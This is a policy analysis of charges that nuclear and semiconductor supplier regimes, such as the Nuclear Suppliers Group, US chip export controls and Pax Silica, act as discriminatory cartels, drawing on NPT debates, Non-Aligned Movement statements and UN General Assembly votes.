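# Charges that semiconductor supplier regimes are discriminatory cartels

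## What is a supplier regime, and do chip controls amount to one?

A supplier regime is a group of states that export a sensitive kind of good and agree on common rules for selling it, which each member applies through its own national licences. The best known of the four such regimes is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal group of 48 governments that sets guidelines for nuclear exports. States outside it have objected for decades that a club of sellers decides what everyone else may buy. Chip controls now face a similar objection. These are export controls on advanced chips, chipmaking machines and access to computing power, which the United States leads and some of its allies partly match. China, the main target, calls these controls technology denial, meaning the refusal of technology that a state wants for civilian purposes. So do many members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM),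 a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states that negotiates jointly in disarmament forums. The strongest form of the complaint is that the suppliers are a discriminatory cartel.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is clearly a supplier regime. It is less clear whether the chip controls rest on a comparable arrangement, which matters to the charge because a cartel generally needs some agreement among its members.

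### Licences, lists and dual-use items

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Most trade doesn't need one. Governments publish control lists of the items that may, describing each by its technical properties, such as a chip's processing performance. An exporter checks whether its product matches an entry and then whether the destination requires a licence. In the American system, advanced computing chips fall under entry 3A090 and China is in D:5, a group of arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's client alert. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes and administers the rules.) If a licence is required, officials consider the buyer and the declared use, then grant the licence,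 refuse it or attach conditions. A licence requirement is therefore not a ban, though it comes close to one when officials refuse nearly every application for a given country.

The officials are trying to prevent diversion, the passing of a controlled item to a user or use that the licence or rule forbids. This involves more than technical questions because many controlled items are dual-use, meaning that they have legitimate civilian applications but can also help to make or run weapons. Machine tools and lasers are the standard nuclear examples. A data-centre chip is a more awkward case because the same processor can train a model for drug discovery or for military targeting, and nothing about the chip itself determines which. A supplier who points to the military use and a buyer who points to the civilian one are therefore both describing the chip correctly.

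### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device. It is not based on a treaty. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes it as an informal group of states that voluntarily agrees on guidelines. Japan's mission in Vienna receives and distributes the group's documents, and the chair of the annual plenary meeting rotates. Its members include China and Russia.

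The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* describes the group's public guidelines, which have two parts. Part I covers material and equipment designed specifically for nuclear use: fissile material, reactors, and enrichment and reprocessing plant. To buy these from a member, a state without nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive safeguards, meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects all nuclear material in the country. Part II covers dual-use goods, and members added it in 1992 after discovering how far Iraq had advanced its nuclear weapons programme with such imports. It requires safeguards only on the activity or facility for which the buyer wants the item. Under both parts, the buyer gives assurances that the goods will not contribute to a weapon, protects them against theft, and promises not to pass nuclear material on without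 the original exporter's consent. Since 2004, a "catch-all" clause has also let members block the export of an item listed in neither part if they suspect it is going to a weapons programme.

Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new list entry or a new member. But they decide only on the rules, and the exporting country's government decides each application to export a particular pump or furnace. The group also cannot enforce its guidelines. In January 2001 Russia sent nuclear fuel to India, although 32 of the then 34 members had declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments.

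Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) make their own licensing decisions but coordinate them by sharing information. When a member refuses a licence, it is supposed to tell the others, so that a buyer cannot take the same request from country to country until one agrees. The group also expects its members not to make a sale identical or similar to one that another member has refused. Of all the NSG's procedures, this one looks most like an agreement among sellers, which makes it the best starting point for a critic who wants to call the group a cartel. The suppliers answer that the practice exists to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and that, without it, the least careful exporter would set the standard for all of them.

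The other three regimes share this basic pattern of common lists and national licences:

- The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could serve chemical or biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with their components and the technology behind them.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, including electronics.

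Chips and chipmaking machines would naturally belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its list does contain some of them.

### Who holds the chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain held by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Advanced chipmaking has several successive chokepoints in different countries. American firms, Nvidia above all, design most of the processors that train AI models. They use software from a handful of companies, the largest of which are also American. Factories print the circuits with lithography machines, which project a pattern onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories rely on. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply the equipment that coats and develops the silicon wafer, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make much of the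 equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor.

The factory itself is most likely in Taiwan. Taiwan accounts for around 70% of the revenue of pure-play foundries, which make chips only to other companies' designs, according to an estimate that AI CERTs, a certification vendor, attributes to the market-research firm TrendForce. The figure is second-hand and includes old, simple chips as well as new ones. Taiwan's share is probably higher at the leading edge, where one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most AI processors.

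No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States can stop Nvidia from selling to a Chinese customer, but if it stops only its own toolmakers from selling to a Chinese factory, some of the orders will go to Japanese and Dutch firms. American officials have responded by extending US law to goods made in other countries and by persuading other countries that hold chokepoints to adopt their own export controls.

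### How American rules reach foreign goods

The United States controls foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI processor to a Chinese design for a customer in China, with no American parts. The chip needs an American licence if it meets the technical description on the control list and is either the direct product of certain American software or technology or made in a plant whose essential equipment is the direct product of such software or technology. On an ordinary understanding of jurisdiction, the United States would have no say in this sale. Practically every advanced factory uses American machines, so the condition on plant equipment covers nearly every advanced chip. Foreign manufacturers comply because Washington can penalise them and cut off their supply of American tools and spare parts. The rule for advanced computing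 chips applies to destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster noted that the interim rule BIS published in November 2026 kept that scope.

A second test, known as *de minimis*, subjects foreign goods to US rules if their controlled American content exceeds a set percentage. In October 2023, BIS lowered that percentage to zero for certain lithography machines, which brought some of ASML's older models under American licensing for shipments to advanced Chinese factories. It made an exception for machines covered by the exporting country's own export controls.

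### The Dutch and Japanese controls

That exception shows how the second method works. The Dutch government had withheld a licence to export extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. The Netherlands and Japan held talks with Washington in January 2023, and each then announced new controls on chipmaking equipment. No government has published the outcome of the talks. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list from July 2023 and required case-by-case licences for exports to all but about 40 trusted destinations. The Dutch rule took effect that September and covered ASML's more capable deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Neither rule mentions China. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its rule to two more deep ultraviolet models, which the American *de minimis* change had already covered. From then on, ASML applied to The Hague instead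 of Washington for licences for those models.

Chip controls are a set of overlapping national lists. Each government wrote its own list, chose its own dates and decides on its own licences, and the lists do not match exactly. But the governments' choices were not fully independent. If the Netherlands or Japan had declined to act, American rules might have covered their exports anyway. When BIS widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted some thirty countries, including these two. The exemption rewards allies that keep comparable controls and leaves the threat in place for other countries.

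The United States, Japan and the Netherlands can't easily coordinate chip controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, because Russia is also a member and significant decisions are made by consensus. Consensus has been very hard to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote that Russia had reportedly vetoed recent efforts to add entries to the Wassenaar list, and that this was driving calls for new mechanisms. Suppliers have since tended to agree on a control in a small group and then enact it country by country. In September 2024, for instance, BIS placed controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools and waived the licence requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

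The Russian veto explains only part of this. The United States imposed its first broad chip controls alone in October 2022. A measure aimed so largely at one country would have been an odd fit for Wassenaar even without Russia, and several members that sell a great deal to China might also have objected.

### Does Pax Silica set export rules?

The nearest thing to a club for chip suppliers is Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands stayed out at first, as Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported, but has since joined.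 The European Union signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which has endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement but is not a formal signatory, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*.

The membership does not look much like a supplier regime's either. India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Chile and the Philippines have signed, and all five belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. India has sought for years to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) but is still outside it.

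The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to reduce "excessive dependencies", to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and to try to give trusted partners access to AI technology at every level. Its only phrase on export controls is about "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", and the word "respective" leaves each government with its own rules. When an Australian journalist asked at the launch whether membership would mean curtailing exports to China, Jacob Helberg, the American official responsible, did not answer directly. In March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found no licensing requirements attached to the initiative yet.

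On 15 November 2026, ten of Pax Silica's participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), a reprint of the State Department's release. They defined the "sensitive technologies" they mean to protect together and resolved to set up working groups. The definition covers technology that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, as well as technology that would give them "undue economic leverage over the participants". The NSG's guidelines have no equivalent to the economic ground. They concern weapons, and a member that refused a reactor sale to protect its own bargaining position would be acting outside their stated purpose. The economic leverage clause therefore gives more support to the charge that Pax Silica is a cartel than anything in its founding text.

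It is still a definition, not a rule. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) concluded that the signatories had produced no common control list and no legally binding joint export restrictions on China. The report comes from a Chinese news site that is usually critical of Washington and has little reason to play down American coordination. Three days after the signing, WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency, still called the working groups "proposed" and described talks about what they could deliver in six months. The groups may yet turn to export rules. So far, signing has not even exempted a member from the existing ones. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November, and the next day BIS filed its new rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

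### What the charge says

Chip controls are partly coordinated national rules, not a formal group like the NSG. Governments apply them through national licences, as in a supplier regime, but no body of members has agreed on a common list, published guidelines or makes decisions by consensus. This makes the charge of "cartel" easier for suppliers to rebut, since a critic first has to show that there is an agreement. It is less favourable to excluded states, which the controls restrict but which have no vote on the rules. India and Pakistan could at least apply to join the NSG and argue about its criteria. The chip controls have no membership to apply for, and Washington can change its own rules without anyone else's consent.

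Critics who call the suppliers a discriminatory cartel are making two separate charges, since a single seller can discriminate and a cartel can treat all its customers alike. The cartel charge is that the suppliers act together to restrict what reaches the market, so as to keep for themselves the advantage that their chokepoints give them. The discrimination charge is that they grant or refuse the same goods according to which state is asking rather than how the buyer will use them, under rules that the excluded states had no part in making.

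## Why do non-aligned states call the Nuclear Suppliers Group a discriminatory cartel?

Both charges are decades older than the chip controls. Non-aligned states have pressed them most persistently against the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), though seldom in those words. The members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty act as a bloc at its meetings. They set out their case in NAM's working paper *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019), and have reused that title for later papers, including one in 2026. Indonesia also read out two statements for the bloc on 4 May 2026 at the treaty's review conference, which is held about every five years. In one, NAM's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) to the committee on peaceful uses, the bloc complained of "non inclusive and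 targeted export control regimes". The other, also titled *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), went to the committee on safeguards.

None of these three texts contains the word "cartel" or names the NSG. "Cartel" is a blunter word for one part of the complaint, that the sellers set terms among themselves and the buyers must accept them or go without.

### A club of sellers in London

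India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in the 1950s, with American heavy water, for peaceful purposes only. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its word. The test did not break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had never joined.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* describes India's 1974 nuclear test as proof that buyers could misuse technology sold for peaceful purposes. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporters, had already been working since 1971 on a list of goods whose export should trigger inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But France, a major exporter, was outside both the treaty and the committee, so the suppliers needed a forum that could include it. Seven governments (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain,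 France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting privately in London in 1975 and became known as the London Club.

The London talks were partly an attempt to stop sellers from competing on security conditions by having them all hold to the same minimum. In the mid-1970s France was arranging to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and West Germany had agreed to supply Brazil with a complete fuel cycle. An exporter that refused to sell such plants on security grounds could lose its reactor orders to one that included them in the deal. Critics who call this a cartel have a point, because the sellers did agree not to compete on one of the terms of sale, though they did not agree on prices or quantities.

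The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the resulting guidelines in 1978. They built on three conditions that the Zangger Committee had set: a promise not to use the goods for explosives, IAEA safeguards, and the same terms for any resale. The London suppliers added physical protection and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Buyers first saw the terms after the sellers had settled them. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, the group then did not meet regularly until 1991. In 1992 it adopted its dual-use list and the comprehensive safeguards condition.

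### The bargain in the treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968 and has 191 members. It recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states, because they had tested a weapon before 1967, and forbids the others to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the Inalienable Right to Nuclear*, a brief from an Indian defence institute, judges that states without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their side of the bargain for 55 years. BASIC, in *A Broken Bargain?*, argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, although its drafters meant them to support one another.

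The treaty is discriminatory even without the suppliers' rules. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept the comprehensive inspections that every other member must, and the non-aligned bloc asks them to do so. All five also belong to the NSG, so the states the treaty privileges are also among the sellers that non-aligned governments deal with.

Two provisions govern trade. Under Article III(2), members promise not to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material is under safeguards. Article IV, which the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* reproduces, has two paragraphs:

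- The first protects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II", the articles that forbid spreading or acquiring weapons.
- The second commits members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and gives them a right to take part in it.

The treaty has no court or standing body to decide how these provisions fit together, which leaves each exporter to interpret its own obligations.

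### Conditions that the treaty does not contain

The Non-Aligned Movement argues that the treaty attaches only one condition to civilian nuclear trade, IAEA safeguards, and that the suppliers have added others. In 2019 it argued that nothing in the treaty rules out a transfer because of the "sensitivity" of the technology. In 2026 it asked treaty members to drop every restriction on transfers to fellow members with comprehensive safeguards, calling such restrictions inconsistent with the treaty's letter and spirit. It also told the conference that the arrival of small modular reactors must not create "new benchmarks" that put developing countries at a disadvantage.

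The bloc is right that the suppliers added rules that are not in Article III(2) of the treaty. These cover physical protection, the exporter's consent to resale, restraint in selling enrichment plants, and dual-use goods such as machine tools.

They call enrichment sensitive because the centrifuges that enrich uranium to the 5% or so that most power reactors need can also enrich it to the 90% that a bomb needs, and most of the work lies in the early stages. A country could build such a plant lawfully, under inspection, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. Inspectors may detect a diversion, but they can't take the plant away. Iran, the obvious current example, has enriched uranium to near weapons grade, insists that its programme is civilian and has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear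 nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), accused a group of states of having worked for decades to "demonise" parts of a right that the treaty guarantees.

The United States answers that the right in Article IV was always conditional. Members hold it "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a state seeking a weapon cannot invoke it. Washington also argues that a right to develop something does not oblige anyone else to sell it. Wendy Sherman, then the chief American negotiator with Iran, told senators in October 2013 that Article IV does not mention a right to enrichment. On this view, the phrase "fullest possible" lets each exporter judge what is possible.

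Non-aligned states argue that the treaty obliges members to help with the exchange, because they "undertake to facilitate" it. They also cite Article III(3), which requires safeguards to avoid hampering the economic or technological development of treaty members.

The treaty's wording only partly supports each side. "Undertake to facilitate" must impose some obligation, and a supplier that refused all nuclear trade with a state in good standing would find it hard to justify that under the text. But the clause doesn't name any item that a supplier has to sell. The phrase "without discrimination" appears in the paragraph about developing nuclear energy, not the one about exchange, and the bloc applies it to both when it demands transfers without discrimination. A seller that supplies reactors and fuel but declines to supply an enrichment plant hasn't clearly broken the treaty, although it has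 added a condition of its own.

Because the treaty leaves so much open, suppliers rely on what its members agreed later. The NSG describes itself in a document that the IAEA first circulated in September 1997. The version issued as the IAEA's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* cites the 1990 Review Conference, where the committee on Article III recommended that suppliers insist on safeguards over all of a buyer's nuclear activities and coordinate their controls on weapons-relevant items that Article III(2) does not cover. The NSG did both in 1992. The recommendations carry less weight because the 1990 conference as a whole ended without a final declaration. In 1995, however, treaty members endorsed the safeguards condition in one of the decisions that accompanied the treaty's indefinite extension.

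The non-aligned states now repeat that condition in their own papers, almost in the words of the 1995 decision. A rule that a group of suppliers had adopted for itself became a general commitment within three years, and its critics want it applied more fully. The main remaining dispute over conditions is about what suppliers ask for beyond comprehensive safeguards.

Dual-use controls have not won the same acceptance. The 2010 Review Conference called on states to ensure that their nuclear-related exports do not "directly or indirectly" assist the development of weapons. It also encouraged them to draw on multilaterally negotiated guidelines when writing national controls, but did not name any group. Suppliers can read "indirectly" as covering machine tools, and the guidelines as including their own. The bloc also quotes the passage on indirect assistance, but directly after demanding strict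 conditions for trade with states outside the treaty. It can fairly object to the suppliers' reading of the passage on guidelines, because the NSG did not negotiate its own with the states that have to meet them.

### Rules made without the buyers

A government could accept all of the NSG's conditions and still object to how the suppliers decided on them. Non-aligned states want control arrangements to be "transparent and open to participation by all States". Articles III and IV of the NPT can't settle this part of the dispute, because neither covers who may draw up common export rules.

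The suppliers first reply that those rules have only modest legal standing. In a document collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), the Zangger Committee says its understandings "have no status in international law" and are arrangements that each member enters into unilaterally. The NSG's guidelines are voluntary in the same way. A government doesn't need a foreign customer's consent to set the terms on which its own firms may export.

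This defence works well for one exporter but less well for 48 acting together. A buyer can turn to another supplier if one sets an unwelcome condition, but when almost every supplier sets the same condition, a country that needs a reactor has to meet it, whatever its formal status. The suppliers may well be right that the least careful exporter would otherwise set the standard, but in arguing this they concede that their agreement gives them power over people who had no part in making it.

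The claim that recipients had no say at all was fairer in 1978 than it is now, because South Africa and Belarus belong to both the Non-Aligned Movement and the NSG. Their position can look odd from outside. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee* includes a paper on export procedures from the members of the Zangger Committee and another on the "inalienable right" from the non-aligned bloc, and both states belong to both groups. Still, most non-aligned states are outside the NSG.

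The NSG explains its guidelines to these states as a way to let peaceful trade go ahead without contributing to weapons, and without unjustly hindering that trade. At the 2026 Review Conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) held a side event on "responsible nuclear supplier behaviour", with slides that described a conscious effort to balance trade and security interests. The Zangger Committee (2026) likewise presented its conference paper as an answer to the 1995 call for transparency in export controls. That call also spoke of "dialogue and cooperation among all interested States party to the Treaty". Briefings satisfy the request for transparency, but they do not give the states being briefed a vote.

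### The additional protocol

Comprehensive safeguards were designed mainly to let inspectors check the nuclear material that a state has declared. Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991, showed how much a state could do beyond what it had declared. The Agency responded with the additional protocol, a further agreement, based on a 1997 model text, that gives inspectors more information and quicker access to more places. The 2010 Review Conference confirmed that whether to conclude one is each state's sovereign decision.

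Non-aligned states fear, with reason, that suppliers will make the protocol compulsory in practice by refusing to sell to anyone without it. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that, from 2005, only states that had signed the protocol should be able to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. Australia adopted a similar condition for its uranium exports in 2005. The NSG never adopted Bush's general rule, but in 2011, after long resistance from some members, including South Africa, it made the protocol one of its criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. It accepts an approved regional inspection arrangement as an alternative, which suits Argentina and Brazil.

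The bloc defends its position in both of its 2026 statements by calling comprehensive safeguards agreements "the universal standard for verification". If so, a supplier who asks for more is imposing a requirement of its own. The suppliers can answer that these older agreements failed in Iraq and that a seller of enrichment plants is entitled to more assurance than a seller of fuel.

"Compulsory" is too strong for most nuclear trade, since the NSG's guidelines still allow a country to buy reactors and fuel without the protocol. But "by the back door" fairly describes the enrichment rule, at least for a country that wants to import the technology. Both sides agree that the treaty does not mention the protocol, but they disagree about whether sellers may make a voluntary commitment a condition of sale.

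### Treaty members and favoured outsiders

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty or accepted comprehensive safeguards, and all three have nuclear weapons. The bloc says that some outsiders nevertheless obtain material, technology and know-how for nuclear weapons, "in particular from some nuclear-weapon States". It doesn't name the countries, but it demands a complete ban on such transfers. Civilian examples include the NSG's 2008 decision to exempt India from its comprehensive safeguards condition and the power reactors China has built in Pakistan since joining the group in 2004. India and Pakistan are members of the Movement, but they have no part in this bloc's papers because they are outside the treaty, which probably makes it easier for the others to be blunt.

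On this point the non-aligned states want the suppliers to be stricter, and they read a rule they like into the treaty, as they accuse the suppliers of doing. The bloc says the ban is "stipulated in the Treaty". On the usual reading, Article III(2) allows a member to sell to an outsider so long as the material is under safeguards, even if the outsider has other plants closed to inspectors. The bloc could answer that "the safeguards required by this Article" means comprehensive ones, since the article's first paragraph demands those of treaty members. But suppliers followed the narrower reading in their sales for more than twenty years, and the requirement for comprehensive safeguards came from the NSG in 1992 and the 1995 decision.

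The suppliers' best reply is that their written rule is the one the non-aligned states are asking for. They can also point out that the group has rejected India's and Pakistan's membership bids because neither country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

But the reply defends the rule without explaining India's exemption from it. A treaty member without an additional protocol can fail the NSG's test for enrichment technology, while India can buy reactors and fuel without having accepted comprehensive safeguards. The comparison isn't exact, because the goods are different. Still, the exemption names India, and no other state can obtain it by meeting the same published criteria. This is the strongest support in the non-aligned case for the word "discriminatory", in the sense that suppliers treat a request according to who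 makes it.

### A universal agreement instead

The Non-Aligned Movement holds that "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" are the best way to deal with the spread of weapons. The bloc does not call here for abolishing the NSG, but in the same paragraph it asks for existing arrangements to be open to all states, which would transform the group.

Either version has practical difficulties. A group open to everyone would send its notices of refused licences to the governments whose purchases had caused the alarm. It would also give them a veto if it kept the present rule of consensus. The bloc also wants all IAEA members to decide by consensus on any multilateral arrangements for the nuclear fuel cycle. That would protect a small buyer from terms it dislikes, but also a supplier that preferred to have no common rules.

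Governments tried something close to this in 1980, when the Agency set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all its members, to work out principles under which buyers could rely on deliveries and sellers could rely on buyers' commitment to non-proliferation. The committee stopped work in 1987 without an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been more successful, since it combines near-universal membership with inspections and some trade rules, but chemical suppliers kept the Australia Group going alongside it.

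None of this disproves the non-aligned view that universal rules would be more legitimate, but so far the only alternative to a suppliers' club has been no common rule. The bloc can reply that suppliers have little reason to negotiate seriously while they have the club. Its language has barely changed. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2007) opens with "strong concern" at "unilaterally imposed prescriptions", and the Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025) opens with the same words. The repetition is partly diplomatic habit, but suppliers have also not addressed the complaint in a way that would let the bloc drop it.

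### What the 2026 Review Conference did

The conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and adopted no final document, so it adopted nothing on export controls. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced he would not put the draft forward. It was the third failure in a row, and Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes Viet calling it "disastrous for this regime".

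Export controls do not seem to have caused the review conference to fail. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a paragraph on Iran's compliance with the treaty, followed closely by disputes over North Korea and Ukraine. When Viet asked for agreement at least on ways to strengthen the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. Russia and China are members of the NSG, so the disagreement was not simply between suppliers and excluded states.

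The bloc's call to lift restrictions on treaty members therefore did not get past committee, and the suppliers gained no new endorsement of their guidelines. Treaty members last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The deadlock makes it easier for suppliers to argue that a universal forum cannot write export rules. It also hurts them, because they rely on texts from that forum to show that anyone outside their group accepts what they do, and the newest of those texts is now sixteen years old.

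## What do the UN votes on "peaceful uses" show?

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, whereas the treaty's review conferences need consensus. China has used the Assembly to put a version of the non-aligned complaint to all 193 UN members. It submitted resolutions titled "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security" in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026, and the Assembly adopted all four. "Peaceful uses" means civilian uses of technology that could also serve weapons. Chinese officials cite the votes as proof that most of the world objects to technology denial.

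Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so no exporter has to change its rules because of them. They matter mainly as a record of what governments will support in public. Maletta and colleagues give the results for the first three:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |

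The last column counts the rest of the 193 members. All the figures are for the full Assembly, and they differ from the totals in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes on each text some weeks earlier. Support passed half of the UN's membership only in 2024, while the number of opponents never changed.

### What the Assembly asked for

*The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reproduces the first resolution, which had 27 co-sponsors. Its preamble recognises an "inalienable right" of all states to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Both phrases come from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain similar language about exchange. But the resolution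 extends the right from treaty members and nuclear energy to all states and technology in general, subject to "relevant international obligations".

The preamble also repeats, nearly word for word, the Non-Aligned Movement's calls for universal agreements and open control arrangements. It says these arrangements should put "no restrictions" on access to what developing countries require for sustainable development. Read literally, that would bar a supplier from refusing an enrichment plant to any developing country that needed one for its power programme.

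The operative part, which sets out the Assembly's requests, is much milder. It urges states, "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations", to promote cooperation and not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". Nearly every exporter thinks its own controls pass that test, and the resolution appoints nobody to decide whether they do, so a government could vote for it without intending to change any of its licence rules.

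The wording fits the discrimination charge better than the cartel charge. The Assembly objected to "undue restrictions" and asked for non-discriminatory rules that all states could help write, but it did not accuse suppliers of holding back goods to preserve their own advantage.

### The 2024 rewording

In 2021 and 2022 the Assembly noted with concern that undue restrictions "persist". In 2024 it described them as "increasing" and as including "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". "Unilateral coercive measures" is the UN term, used mainly by critics, for sanctions and trade restrictions that states impose without Security Council authority. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), China took this language from recent summit declarations of the Non-Aligned Movement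 and of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries. The 2024 resolution also describes non-proliferation arrangements as a means of imposing such restrictions.

The demands on the regimes softened even as the complaint became harsher. In 2022 the Assembly wanted them "open to participation by all states", but in 2024 it wanted them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) could claim that its briefings already meet the second standard, but not the first. China also dropped some of its own proposals. In 2022 it had wanted the Assembly to negotiate a universal framework and set up a working group or a group of experts. By 2024, as Maletta and colleagues point out, the only new step proposed was "formulating guiding principles as appropriate".

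The ministry's list of main changes includes the harsher language but leaves out the softer wording on membership. China was probably trying to win over hesitant governments, which could more easily accept a stronger complaint about sanctions than a demand to open up the regimes. China also belongs to the NSG and may have wanted to keep its influence there, which would shrink if every state could join.

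### Where the extra votes came from

Between 2021 and 2022, yes votes rose by 16. Abstentions fell by four and the number of states not voting fell by 12, so most of the net gain corresponds to higher turnout.

Fifteen states that had not voted in favour in 2022 did so in 2024. Two of them had previously voted against, seven had abstained and six had not voted. Four earlier supporters did not vote in favour again, so the net gain was eleven. The six earlier non-votes are hard to interpret because a delegation may miss a vote on purpose or simply be out of the room. Of the 81 states that had opposed or abstained in 2022, nine switched to support, including Brazil, which had abstained. Argentina moved from abstention to opposition, which helped to keep the number of opponents at 53 even though two had switched to support.

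China worked to win these votes. In September 2024, three months before the Assembly voted, it held a summit in Beijing with 53 African countries. The summit's joint declaration called the peaceful use of technology "an inalienable right conferred by international law on all countries" and committed its signatories to support the resolution. If all of them did so, they supplied 54 of the 105 votes, including China's. A government might well make such a promise for the sake of its relations with Beijing, whatever it thought of export controls.

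Lobbying does not explain all of the African support. Thirteen African states had co-sponsored the resolution in 2021, almost three years before the summit. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*, a summary of the 2021 committee debate, records a complaint from China's delegate that the United States had also lobbied, calling on others to vote no. He made it while explaining why China would vote against a separate text on compliance with disarmament agreements. Some votes on both sides may therefore have had little to do with the resolution's content.

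### What supporters meant

The 2021 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The following June, he published replies from 32 governments and the European Union in the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022).

Several states raised the nuclear disputes again in their replies. Egypt, which supported the resolution in 2022, rejected making the additional protocol a condition of cooperation. Saudi Arabia opposed agreements outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that obstruct developing countries' access to technology. This objection would cover the NSG's guidelines, although the passage doesn't name them. Pakistan complained about the group's special treatment of India.

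Other supporters had different targets. Cuba and Iran used the resolutions to protest against American and European sanctions. Iran did not send the Secretary-General a reply, but its delegate spoke in a First Committee debate in November 2022, summarised in the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. He criticised export control regimes set up by small groups of countries and said that American coercive measures, for example, hamper the development of the countries they target. Pakistan's delegate linked access to technology with recovery from the pandemic and with climate change. An older argument over vaccines and the biological weapons convention also became part of the debate.

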